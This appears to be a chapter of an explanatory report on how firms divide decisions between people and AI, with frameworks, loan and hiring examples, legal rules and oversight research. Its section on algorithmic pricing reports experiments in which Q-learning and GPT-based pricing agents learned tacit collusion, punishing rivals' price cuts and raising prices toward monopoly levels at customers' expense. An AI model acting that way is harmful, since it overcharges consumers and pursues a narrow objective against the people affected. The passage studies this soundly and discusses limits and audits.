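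A difference in goals can look like a difference in information. Rastogi and colleagues note that bankers may care about their relationship with a client as well as the risk of default. If a banker approves a loan to keep a valued client and the AI would refuse it, the disagreement doesn't show that either misjudged the risk. A model may also be designed around a substitute for the real goal. Rastogi and colleagues cite a hospital tool that used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for their need for care, which contributed to worse decisions for Black patients. More data would not have corrected this, because the tool was predicting cost instead of need.

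### Ambiguity and risk

*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, rates decisions by ambiguity, meaning how clearly the data determine the answer, and by risk, meaning the consequences of a wrong answer. Low-risk decisions have little impact and people can reverse them. The two ratings produce four types of decision, which the briefing illustrates with One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that had more than 50 AI agents running in early 2026.

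| Type | Ambiguity | Risk | Who does what | Example at One New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | AI acts and learns within a frame set in advance, and a process owner watches for patterns | Selecting customers for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | People set limits, monitor the AI and handle exceptions, and a risk owner is in charge of learning | Upgrading a customer's plan or opening a support ticket |
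| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI frame the problem together, and people monitor the results and learn from them | Generating campaign ideas and content |
| Strategic | High | High | Executives frame the problem and learn from the outcome, and AI supports the acting | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

The duties in the fourth column come from dividing each decision into framing, acting and learning. Framing means defining the problem, the constraints and the criteria for success. Acting covers everything from gathering information to carrying out the approved steps. Learning means monitoring outcomes, holding somebody accountable for them and updating the system.

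Ambiguity resembles low specificity, but even a specific question can have an uncertain answer. The lender's goal and options are perfectly specific, but the credit file doesn't determine who will repay, and the AI gets 12% of applications wrong. A high specificity rating alone is therefore a poor reason to leave a decision to AI.

Decisions of the consequential type have high stakes, but they call for limits and monitoring rather than a person approving every case. Leaders at the company One New Zealand decided that it must never get a price wrong for a customer, and used that limit to determine which customer interactions AI could handle alone. The company introduces agents to small groups of customers before extending them to more. MIT CISR reports that having a person answer every question would have slowed the service without necessarily improving it. In this matrix, decisions call for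 human leadership when they are ambiguous as well as risky.

However, the risk of a decision can depend on the structure the matrix is supposed to help choose. At One New Zealand, generating campaign content counted as low risk because marketing staff could correct mistakes before they did any harm. The teams are now developing campaigns that agents would run from start to finish, which MIT CISR describes as a move from exploratory to strategic decisions. The agents may write the same advertisements as before, but nobody would check them first. If a firm rates a task as low risk because people review it, and then removes the review because the task is low risk, its reasoning is circular. It can avoid this by rating the risk as though nobody would review individual cases.

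MIT CISR based the matrix on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine global companies in 2025 and 2026, although the note to its figure gives 29 interviews. The companies were in telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and law. The interviews can show how executives sort decisions, but not whether the sorting leads to better decisions. The results from One New Zealand don't show this either. An agent there cut the time needed to select customers for a campaign by 60%, and agents resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in the company's app. These figures measure speed and volume, and the briefing gives no error rates or comparison with another way of dividing the work.

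### Doing the work, leading it and approving it

Acting is a broad category that includes both searching for options and authorising one of them, two steps that Parasuraman and colleagues had already separated in 2000. A manager who learns that "AI supports acting" still doesn't know who gives the final approval.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, published in November 2026, measured some of these roles separately. Each of 289 American adults considered nine everyday or work scenarios from a pool of 45. For each scenario, they rated how much of the task they would want AI to do, how much they would need to collaborate with it, and how far it should lead. People who wanted the AI to lead more also wanted it to do more of the task. Once the study allowed for the other factors, ratings of collaboration were not related to how much of the task people wanted AI to do, so someone can want AI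 to do most of a task and still want to stay closely involved.

In their own words, 66% of participants who gave usable answers asked the AI to help or advise, 48% asked it to carry out the task, and 26% asked for both. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. The person would make the last decision, and the agent would then take the last step by booking the appointment. Puranam gives the right to accept or reject the other party's work to whoever comes last in the sequence. That holds only if the sequence includes just the decisions, not the actions that follow them.

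The study concludes that people often want to keep final authority, but its evidence for this is weak. People explicitly asked for review, approval or a right to override in only 9% of the answers. The study also put the question only to people who would accept at least a little automation, and the scenarios were hypothetical. These preferences may help a firm predict which arrangements its staff and customers will accept, but they don't show which arrangement makes the best decisions.

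### Making the AI earn its autonomy

The frameworks so far rate the decision and the information behind it. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, also rates the particular AI's record. HAIF stands for Human-AI Integration Framework, and Bara designed it for project teams whose AI tools produce code, documents and analyses. A team rates each task on four inputs:

- *Structuredness* is how well defined the inputs, constraints and expected output are.
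- *Verifiability* is how feasible it is to check the output.
- *Consequence of error* is high if a mistake could have legal, financial, safety or reputational effects.
- *Demonstrated capability* is how well the AI has done on this type of task, from unproven through emerging and established to mature.

The ratings place a task in one of four tiers. In Tier 1 a person does the work with AI's help. In Tier 2 the AI produces the output and a person reviews all of it before use, which makes it an AI-first sequence. In Tier 3 the output goes into use first, and people check a sample afterwards. In Tier 4 the AI works alone within set limits, and people handle exceptions and audit the work periodically. A team can also bar AI from a task.

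| Structuredness | Verifiability | Demonstrated capability | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High | High | Established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High | Medium | Established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium | Medium | Established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium | Medium | Emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | AI barred |
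| Low on either structuredness or verifiability | | Any | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | AI barred |
| Any | Any | Unproven | Tier 1, as a pilot | Tier 1, as a pilot | AI barred |

The table has no entry for 7 of the 36 possible combinations of the first three inputs. For example, it assigns no tier to a highly structured, easily verified task on which the AI's record is still emerging, even though many teams will start with that kind of task.

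Bara's main rule is that an AI can improve its capability rating only through evidence from lower tiers. A model that has never done a type of task starts as unproven, however well it does on other tasks. To move from Tier 1 to Tier 2, it must complete at least three work cycles with an acceptable error rate and no critical errors. Moving from Tier 2 to Tier 3 takes at least five such cycles, and from Tier 3 to Tier 4 at least eight. A single critical error is enough to move it down, and any team member can order this without approval. Promotion is deliberately harder than demotion because teams under pressure tend to delegate too much.

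Requiring evidence on the particular task makes sense because even a model as capable as Claude Fable 5 can be a weak judge of research proposals. But the number of cycles is a poor measure of that evidence. If a team checks ten cases in each of three cycles and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 cases and no errors, it could be at most about 1%. A lender deciding whether to trust its AI should therefore count cases rather than cycles, and count sound and unsound applications separately.

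The rule also creates a deadlock when the consequences of error are high, because the table excludes an unproven AI from the task and the AI then can't build the track record it needs to qualify. Bara offers no clear solution. A lender could test its AI on old applications with known outcomes and count the results as evidence, since mistakes in the test would harm nobody.

HAIF has not been tested in the field, and Bara describes its thresholds as reasoned estimates that need calibration. HAIF also depends on people who can check the AI's work. Bara argues that checking work is generally easier than producing it, which is true of a sorting program that a developer can run on examples but less true of a prediction about a person's next three years in a job.

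### One hiring decision under three frameworks

Suppose 600 people apply for one accounting job, and the firm has a few weeks to choose 20 to interview and hire one of them. Its AI has never screened applicants before, and a bad hire or a discrimination complaint would be expensive.

Treated as a single task, hiring an accountant gets a different answer from each of the three frameworks. The 2019 table favours an AI-first sequence, because the set of alternatives is large, some delay is acceptable and rejected applicants may want reasons. The fit is imperfect, because that row is also meant for decisions with high specificity, and "a good accountant for this firm" is hard to define. In the CISR matrix the decision is strategic, so people lead and AI supports them. This rating is an inference, because MIT CISR asks whether to use AI in hiring but doesn't place hiring in the matrix. HAIF doesn't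 allow the firm to use its AI at all, because the stakes are high and the AI is unproven.

Breaking the decision into parts brings the frameworks closer together in some places and further apart in others.

| Part of the decision | 2019 table | CISR matrix | HAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining a good accountant | People, because specificity is low | People frame the decision | AI barred |
| Checking for a required licence | Full delegation | Consequential: AI acts within limits and people handle exceptions | AI barred at first; Tier 2 once it has an established record |
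| Choosing 20 of the 600 | AI-first sequence | Strategic: people lead with AI's support | AI barred |
| Choosing one of the 20 | Aggregated structure | Strategic: people lead with AI's support | AI barred |

All three frameworks leave the definition of a good accountant to people, and none lets AI make the final choice alone. This agreement is useful because it follows from different reasoning in each framework. However, a recruiter who asks a language model to write the job requirements has let AI do some of the framing without deciding to.

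The frameworks differ most on the shortlist. The 2019 table puts AI first because AI is generally good at getting through a long list and a person makes the decision afterwards. That person can catch an unsuitable applicant whom the AI let through, but not a suitable one among the 580 it left out. HAIF takes into account whether anyone could discover an error (verifiability), and it bars the AI here because the firm never learns how the people it rejected would have done. The AI-first sequence is therefore reasonable for a firm that worries only about false approvals. HAIF's caution is better founded if false refusals matter too, perhaps because the AI leaves out qualified applicants from one group.

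That caution takes 29 extra hours, because at three minutes per CV, a recruiter needs 30 hours to read all 600 and one hour to read only the AI's 20. Reading only those 20 leaves the other 580 unread. The firm could have a recruiter read 60 of the 580 at random, which would take three hours and give some idea of how many good applicants the AI misses. If that raised verifiability to medium and the AI built up an established record, HAIF would allow Tier 1, in which the recruiter makes the shortlist with AI's help. It would still not allow the AI to make the shortlist alone, because high consequences limit even the best-proven AI to Tier 2, where a person reviews everything.

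The CISR matrix allows clear limits to replace human review of each case, even when the stakes are high, but HAIF does not. For the licence check, the CISR approach seems better because the firm can set a limit that prevents the AI from rejecting anyone. The AI could pass applicants whose licence it finds in the official register and send everyone else to a recruiter, and the firm could check the licence again before making an offer. This limit can't work for the shortlist, because choosing 20 people means rejecting the other 580.

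For the final choice, only the 2019 table leads to a structure in which the AI's judgment counts alongside the recruiter's. Neither the CISR matrix nor HAIF has a category for combining independent judgments by a rule, so a firm that used only those two would not consider this structure and might miss a worthwhile option. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports simulations in which combining human and AI screening improved the match between applicants and jobs and gave the best overall outcome. Simulations are limited evidence for a real firm with an untested AI, but they are a reason to try the AI on past applicants before deciding to bar it.

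The stakes also depend on who would bear the consequences. Overlooking one good accountant among 600 applicants does the firm little harm if it hires another, but the overlooked applicant misses out on a job. Both the CISR matrix and HAIF describe serious consequences mainly as financial, legal or reputational damage, and a firm could easily read that as damage to itself. If it then rated the shortlist as low risk, the shortlist would become an exploratory decision in the CISR matrix and move from "AI barred" to Tier 1 in HAIF, even though the applicants, the software and the number of CVs were the same.

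## Handing the whole decision to AI

In the loan example, full delegation costs the lender 280 units per 1,000 applications, from 80 false refusals and 40 false approvals. That is 90 units less than when the officer decides alone, and it also saves the officer's time. But an officer also does things that the error rates don't measure, such as noticing that a series of applications has come from the same address, so a lender that removes the officer needs another way to catch such patterns.

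### A procedure for delegating

The CISR matrix and HAIF already call for owners, limits and audits. The steps below are in the order they would be carried out, illustrated with the loan example.

1. State the objective, including the cost of each kind of mistake. If the lender told its AI only to minimise defaults, the best policy would be to refuse everybody, which costs 800 units.
2. Bound the scope. The lender might let the AI decide personal loans of up to $5,000 for applicants with at least two years of credit history. If officers decide the other applications, the lender has a split by case.
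3. Set limits, and a stop that works without anybody pressing it.
4. Name an accountable owner, who receives the alerts, can halt the system and answers for its results.
5. Sample the outcomes, and compare them with the error rates that justified the delegation.

The third and fifth steps catch different faults. The AI normally approves 76 of every 100 applications. A batch of 100 would rarely have fewer than 63 or more than 89 approvals by chance, so the lender could make the system stop automatically when a batch falls outside that range. If a software fault caused the system to approve everybody, it would stop after one batch, with about 20 bad loans instead of the usual 4.

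A gradual decline in the AI's accuracy would be easy to miss. If it began approving 30% of unsound applications instead of 20%, its approval rate would rise only from 76% to 78%, but the lender would lose another 100 units per 1,000 applications. Repayment records would reveal the decline only months later. They would never reveal a rise in false refusals, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

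### Fraud detection and dynamic pricing

Fraud detection and dynamic pricing, the automatic adjustment of prices to demand and competition, are the standard examples of full delegation because they meet most of the conditions Shrestha and colleagues set for it. A bank has to accept or block a card payment while the customer waits at the till. The goal is specific, identical payments should get the same answer, and few customers want to know how the model works as long as their payment goes through. An online shop may want to adjust the prices of 50,000 products several times a day, far too many changes for its staff to consider. Carpanese treats dynamic pricing as an operational decision and recommends that AI take the lead in repetitive, efficiency-driven decisions of this kind.

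Both tasks also produce quick feedback, which is not one of the five features. Cardholders report payments they never made, and they complain when the bank blocks one they did make. A shop knows by the evening how much it sold at each price. Many of the bank's mistakes are also easy to reverse, since the customer can confirm the payment by phone.

Feedback on pricing differs from feedback on fraud detection, where the people harmed by a mistake have a reason to report it. The shop sees its own profit, but a customer who pays too much usually has no way of knowing. If the system raises profit at customers' expense, the data will make it look successful.

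### A precise objective that goes wrong

Two competing shops would both earn more if they kept prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without any agreement, because each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pricing algorithms could learn to do this by themselves.

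They used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. The algorithm keeps a table with an estimate, *Q*, of how much profit each price will eventually bring in each situation. Here the situation was the pair of prices that the two sellers had charged in the previous period. After charging price *a* in situation *s*, earning profit *π* and arriving in situation *s*′, the algorithm updates one cell of the table:

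new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*π* + *δ* × the highest *Q* available in *s*′].

The learning rate *α* sets how much weight the latest experience gets, and *δ* sets how much future profit counts. The formula contains nothing about competitors, agreements or retaliation. The algorithms could not communicate and started with no knowledge of the market.

They nevertheless ended up with profits 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the level a monopolist would earn. To find out why, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its price too, and then both gradually returned to the old prices. In more than 95% of cases, this punishment made the original cut unprofitable. When the algorithms had no memory of past prices, and so couldn't punish a price cut, the extra profit almost disappeared.

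The experiment's main weakness is how long the learning took. With mid-range settings, the algorithms took 850,000 periods on average to settle, which is more than a year and a half if they set one price a minute. Prices began to rise much earlier, but a real market would probably change before the algorithms finished learning.

Language models remove most of that delay because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods, with instructions to "maximize the user's profit in the long run". The instructions didn't mention collusion or retaliation, and didn't reveal that the competitor was a computer. Prices still rose quickly above the competitive level. An August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2.

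Small differences in wording had large effects. One version of the instructions included a reminder not to undermine profitability, while the other included a note that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. A manager could easily regard either sentence as harmless. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were substantially higher under the first, which brought total profit close to the monopoly level.

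Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' written plans affected their prices. They reset the experiment to an earlier point, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the experiment continue. The agent then set higher prices than it had with its original plan. So concern about price wars was at least part of the cause of the higher prices, although it is unknown why the models express that concern.

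The agents in these experiments followed instructions that were specific by any ordinary standard, but the objective left out customers' interests. A firm might not consider this a failure, since its profit rose and competition law in most places targets explicit agreements, which the agents never made. The firm still faces some legal risk, though. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." That is a good reason to name a person responsible for the system before it starts.

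### How fragile the high prices are

A simulated market with two identical agents favours collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied this setting using agents built on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights. "Patient" agents were instructed to consider long-term profit, while "short-sighted" ones focused on immediate profit.

| Sellers in the market | Prices above the competitive level |
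|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers weakened the effect, and it nearly disappeared with five sellers. But a difference in model size didn't help customers, because the larger model led in setting a high price and the smaller one followed. The jump to 36% with three sellers also makes it unsafe to assume that each additional competitor lowers prices.

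Prices can also depend on how the firm connects the model to the market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which both sellers offer the same product and the cheaper one gets every customer. Most conventional learning algorithms end up charging close to cost in this market. Language-model agents that saw the raw history of both sellers' prices and set one price per period kept prices high when they faced one another. Agents that received summaries and set probabilities for different prices every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who examines only the model and its instructions could miss the cause of high prices.

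Field evidence comes mostly from older pricing software. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. They had to infer from sudden changes in pricing behaviour which stations had adopted it. In an earlier version of the study, Assad reported that margins in markets with two stations rose by 28% if both adopted the software and did not change if only one did. This fits the idea that the algorithms have to respond to each other for margins to rise. But *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites other research in which prices rose for all sellers when only some had faster pricing technology. A manager therefore cannot rule out the problem by checking that competitors still set prices by hand.

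Limits help only if they are tight enough to affect the agent's choices. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment had a price ceiling, but it was more than twice the price a monopolist would charge. A shop owner who wants to avoid the problem could cap the margin over cost and review margins as well as profit. The owner could also withhold competitors' past prices from the agent, although the agent would then react more slowly to a real change in the market.

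### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

While a wrong objective can do damage for years before anyone objects, a technical fault in a fast system can ruin a firm in a single morning, as happened to the American trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. Its software was a conventional order router with no AI, but it acted without a person approving each order, so AI that trades is equally exposed to this kind of failure.

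Knight's router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market, still contained an unused function. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the firm deployed new code incorrectly in late July, and certain orders then triggered the old function. The router no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* describes how 212 small customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes, or about 1,500 trades a second. According to the SEC's order, Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million closing these positions.

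People at Knight could have intervened. Investment Executive reported that the system sent automated emails about the fault before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Knight also had a tool for monitoring risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that it was not connected to order entry, so exceeding the firm's capital limits did not stop the trading. The router kept sending orders while technicians looked for the cause.

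The loss was over $10 million for every minute of trading. If the losses had built up evenly, Knight would still have lost around $50 million even if an employee had understood the problem and shut down the router within five minutes. For a system this fast, a person with a stop button is too slow to be the main safeguard. US rules already required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders and orders beyond preset capital limits. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that this was the first case brought under those rules. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, which was small compared with the trading loss.

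The lender has more time to intervene than a trading firm. A loan takes hours or days to pay out, so the lender can cancel a faulty batch before any money leaves.

### Statistical rules against experts

The case for leaving people out rests on research much older than modern AI. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parolees in Illinois and counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were favourable in each case. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this tally at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and that the psychiatrists left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl regard this as a clear win for the tally, which is right if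 missing a future failure is the more serious mistake, as it is for the lender.

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons, and the statistical method did at least as well as the experts in all of them. Grove and Meehl later summarised a larger analysis of 136 studies, which Grove and colleagues published in full in 2000. The studies covered predictions about health and human behaviour, from diagnoses to parole violations. The statistical method was clearly more accurate than the experts in 64 studies, about as accurate in another 64, and clearly less accurate in 8.

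Experts often had more information than the rule, and never less, so the comparison tended to give them an advantage. More experience and training made little or no difference to the result. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common that would identify a field where experts do better.

"About equal" covers a wide range. Grove and Meehl called a result a tie unless the gap was at least as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct, adjusted for how close the scores were to 100%. By that standard, the loan officer's 83% and the AI's 88% would be a tie, even though the difference is worth 90 units to the lender. Some of the 64 ties could therefore include differences that mattered in practice, in either direction. Grove and Meehl would choose the rule in a tie because it costs less. Meehl once estimated that deciding a case in a hospital conference cost at least 12 times as much as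 having a clerk apply a formula.

A common objection was that sensible professionals use both formulas and their own judgment. Grove and Meehl replied that when a formula predicts that an applicant will succeed at dental school and the committee predicts failure, the school still has to admit or reject the applicant. This is an argument against letting professionals choose which method to follow in each case, but it doesn't rule out an aggregated structure, in which a fixed rule settles the disagreement.

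Some of the winning formulas included human judgment, so the research does not show that it is useless as information. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment, a 30-item scale predicted outcomes far better than psychiatrists did, but many of its items were impressions from psychiatric examinations. Grove and Meehl distinguish the kind of information from the way it is combined, and their evidence is about how it is combined.

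### The bail study

A larger test of the same idea came from American courts. Judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a machine-learning model to make that prediction and simulated the results of letting it decide. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number of people in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The model could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities.

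Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, which made the comparison difficult. Kleinberg and colleagues relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, so that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. They started with the people a lenient judge had released, whose later behaviour was on record, and worked out which of them would be jailed if the model were used to match a stricter judge's jailing rate. If this would have reduced crime more than the stricter judge's decisions did, the model's selections were better.

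They also considered whether the judges might have had other goals, such as preventing violent crime in particular, and found reductions in every category of crime. Still, the results are simulations, and the model's advantage might shrink if police, lawyers or defendants changed their behaviour in response to it. The study is eight years old and is best read as an early demonstration that a rule can greatly improve a decision that centres on a clear prediction.

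Algorithms do not always predict better than people. In an earlier experiment, members of the public predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm did. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, obtained almost the same result under similar conditions, but the algorithms did better on three other sets of data. The gap was especially large when participants weren't told after each prediction whether they had been right. Judges rarely get such feedback, and neither do loan officers whose borrowers default two years later.

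### A diagnosis without a clinician

LumineticsCore, formerly called IDx-DR, has the authority to test real patients for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. In 2018 it became the first AI system that US regulators authorised to give a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary doctor's practice photograph the patient's retinas, and the system either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

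The trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and produced usable results for 819. Of the 198 who had more than mild disease, the system identified 173 (87%) and missed 25 who needed a specialist. Of the 621 who did not, it cleared 556 (90%) and referred 65 unnecessarily. Missing a patient is the more serious mistake, but the disease usually progresses slowly, and next year's test offers another chance to find it.

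Those figures compare the system with expert graders who had better images. They don't show what would happen to patients without the system, and many people with diabetes never have the examination. Wolf and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 164 young people, published in 2024. Everyone offered the AI examination during a clinic visit completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way. The best argument for delegation here is that an AI examination with known errors can be better than no examination.

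The system also has a narrow scope. It answers one question about adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of the disease, returns no result if the photographs are too poor, and leaves treatment to specialists. A general-purpose model that could discuss any eye disease would be more capable, but testing every decision it might make would be much harder.

### When the law requires a person

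A lender in the European Union has to consider the law as well as cost before handing loan decisions entirely to AI. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Setting an ordinary shop price or briefly blocking a card payment would rarely affect someone that significantly, so these two standard examples of full delegation are legally easier to delegate than a loan decision.

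A fully automated decision is lawful, however, if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, applicants must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Appeals also change the lender's costs. The AI refuses 240 people, of whom 80 are sound. Suppose they all appeal and the officer judges them afresh, with the usual error rates. The officer would approve 68 sound applicants but also 40 unsound ones, and the lender's cost would rise from 280 units to 412. If only the sound applicants appealed, the cost would fall to 212. The right to appeal exists to protect applicants, so a lender shouldn't expect it to reduce costs, but it has good reason to make appeals informative, for example by asking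 for new evidence.

Giving a person the formal right to decide doesn't necessarily avoid Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a woman, and a bank then refused her a loan. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A lender whose officers formally make the decisions but follow a purchased score almost every time would therefore have difficulty presenting those decisions as human.

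The EU's AI Act adds duties for the design and use of AI. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. A person doesn't generally have to approve every case, but for some uses of remote biometric identification two people must confirm a match. These duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

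### Whether reviewers can do what the law expects

The policy scholar Ben Green doubts that human oversight works as lawmakers imagine. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and compared their assumptions with experiments on how people use algorithmic advice. The experiments show that people rely too much on algorithms, a tendency called automation bias, and that those who override an algorithm often make the decision worse. Green also argues that requiring oversight makes a poor algorithm look safe and shifts blame from the officials who bought the system to the employee who failed to catch its mistake.

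Later evidence from bail courts supports much of this. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large American city who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could overrule it. They compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. On average, overruling the algorithm raised the rate of misconduct, such as missing a court date or committing a new crime, by 2.4 percentage points. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing at random which recommendations to overrule.

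The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, which shows that a reviewer can add something and is the best empirical reply to Green. Angelova and colleagues found that these judges made good use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money problems, while the less successful judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. However, the good judges were no more experienced than the others, so a court could not have found them by choosing reviewers by seniority.

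Another reply is that accuracy isn't the only purpose of review. An applicant whose file contains someone else's debt needs a person who will listen and correct the error, and may care about being heard even if the answer stays the same. This argument is persuasive for appeals, where the applicant brings a specific complaint. It is a weaker defence of having an officer confirm 300 automated refusals a day, since none of those applicants gets a hearing.

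Defenders of Article 14 can also point out that it addresses Green's concern by naming automation bias and requiring systems that people can actually oversee. But awareness of a bias doesn't remove it, and operators can use even an excellent override button badly. Green would require an organisation to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, before putting it into use. He also thinks the public or its representatives should be able to reject the plan. His proposal concerns governments, but the requirements for justification and evidence suit a private lender just as well. The lender could give its officers a few hundred old applications with the AI's recommendations, and count how many of their overrides would have saved money.

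## Letting AI narrow or recommend before a person decides

In every AI-first sequence a person makes the final decision, but the AI can contribute in two different ways. It can cut a large set of options to a shortlist from which the person chooses, such as 20 of 600 CVs for a recruiter to consider. Or it can recommend a verdict on each case, which the person accepts or overrules. The recruiter would then receive all 600 CVs, each marked "interview" or "reject", and could still interview somebody the software marked for rejection.

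The loan example mixes the two, because the officer can overrule the AI's approvals but never sees its refusals.

### How long a shortlist should be

A short list may leave out the best option, while a long one gives the person more ways to choose wrongly. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) models this trade-off. An algorithm ranks *n* options and shows the top *k* to a person, who picks the one they rank highest. The aim is to select the single best option. The algorithm decides alone if *k* is 1, and the person decides alone if *k* equals *n*.

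Both rankings contain errors. In the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings, the probability of a ranking is proportional to

*e*^(−*φ* × *d*),

where *d* is the number of pairs in the wrong order and *φ* is the accuracy of whoever does the ranking.

Suppose a buyer has to choose among three suppliers, where A is the best, B is second and C is the worst. Suppose also that each pair in the wrong order halves a ranking's probability, which means that *φ* is about 0.69. The correct ranking, A-B-C, then has a probability of 8 in 21, and the reverse, C-B-A, has 1 in 21. Anyone with this accuracy puts A first 57% of the time, second 29% and last 14%. The table assumes that the AI and the buyer both have this accuracy and err independently.

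| Suppliers on the list | Chance that A is on it | Chance that the buyer picks A if it is there | Chance of ending up with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the AI decides) | 57% | 100% | 57% |
| 2 | 86% | 70% | 60% |
| 3 (the buyer decides) | 100% | 57% | 57% |

A shortlist of two does better than either party alone, even when both are equally accurate. Suppose supplier A is the best, the AI ranks the suppliers C-A-B and the buyer ranks them B-A-C. Each would choose wrongly alone, but the AI drops B and the buyer then picks A over C. The shortlist can also do harm. If the AI ranks them A-C-B and the buyer B-C-A, the AI alone would have been right, but the buyer picks C. Donahue and colleagues proved that, with two options on the list and equal, independent accuracy, the combinations of rankings where the shortlist helps are more likely in total than those where it harms, however many options there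 were at the start.

The gain in the example is less than three percentage points, and it disappears if the AI's order influences the buyer too much. In the extreme case, the buyer treats the AI's ranking as correct and departs from it only by random error. The chance of getting A from a list of two then falls to 48%, because the buyer adds errors but no knowledge. With anchoring this strong, a person choosing from a list always does worse than the AI alone, however accurate either is. In simulations with five options and partial anchoring, the combination still helped if the anchoring was weak or the list was short. A firm that wants its buyer's own judgment could therefore present the shortlist in random order and leave out the scores.

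The result also depends on who is more accurate. If the AI alone would pick A 64% of the time and the buyer alone 57%, a shortlist of two results in A only 62% of the time, so the firm would do better without the buyer. If those accuracies are swapped, the shortlist results in A just over 64% of the time, barely more often than the buyer alone. The accuracy of whoever chooses last matters more, so a shortlist makes most sense when the person is at least as good as the AI at telling the finalists apart.

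The model counts anything but the best option as a failure and ignores reading time. A recruiter who would be happy with any of the ten best applicants can use a shorter list, and one with 600 CVs may not realistically be able to read them all. But the second column of the table still applies to these recruiters. With two suppliers on the list, even a buyer who never made a mistake would get A only 86% of the time. The problem wouldn't show up in the buyer's own record, because in the other 14% of cases they would have correctly chosen the better of two inferior suppliers.

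### Options that never appear

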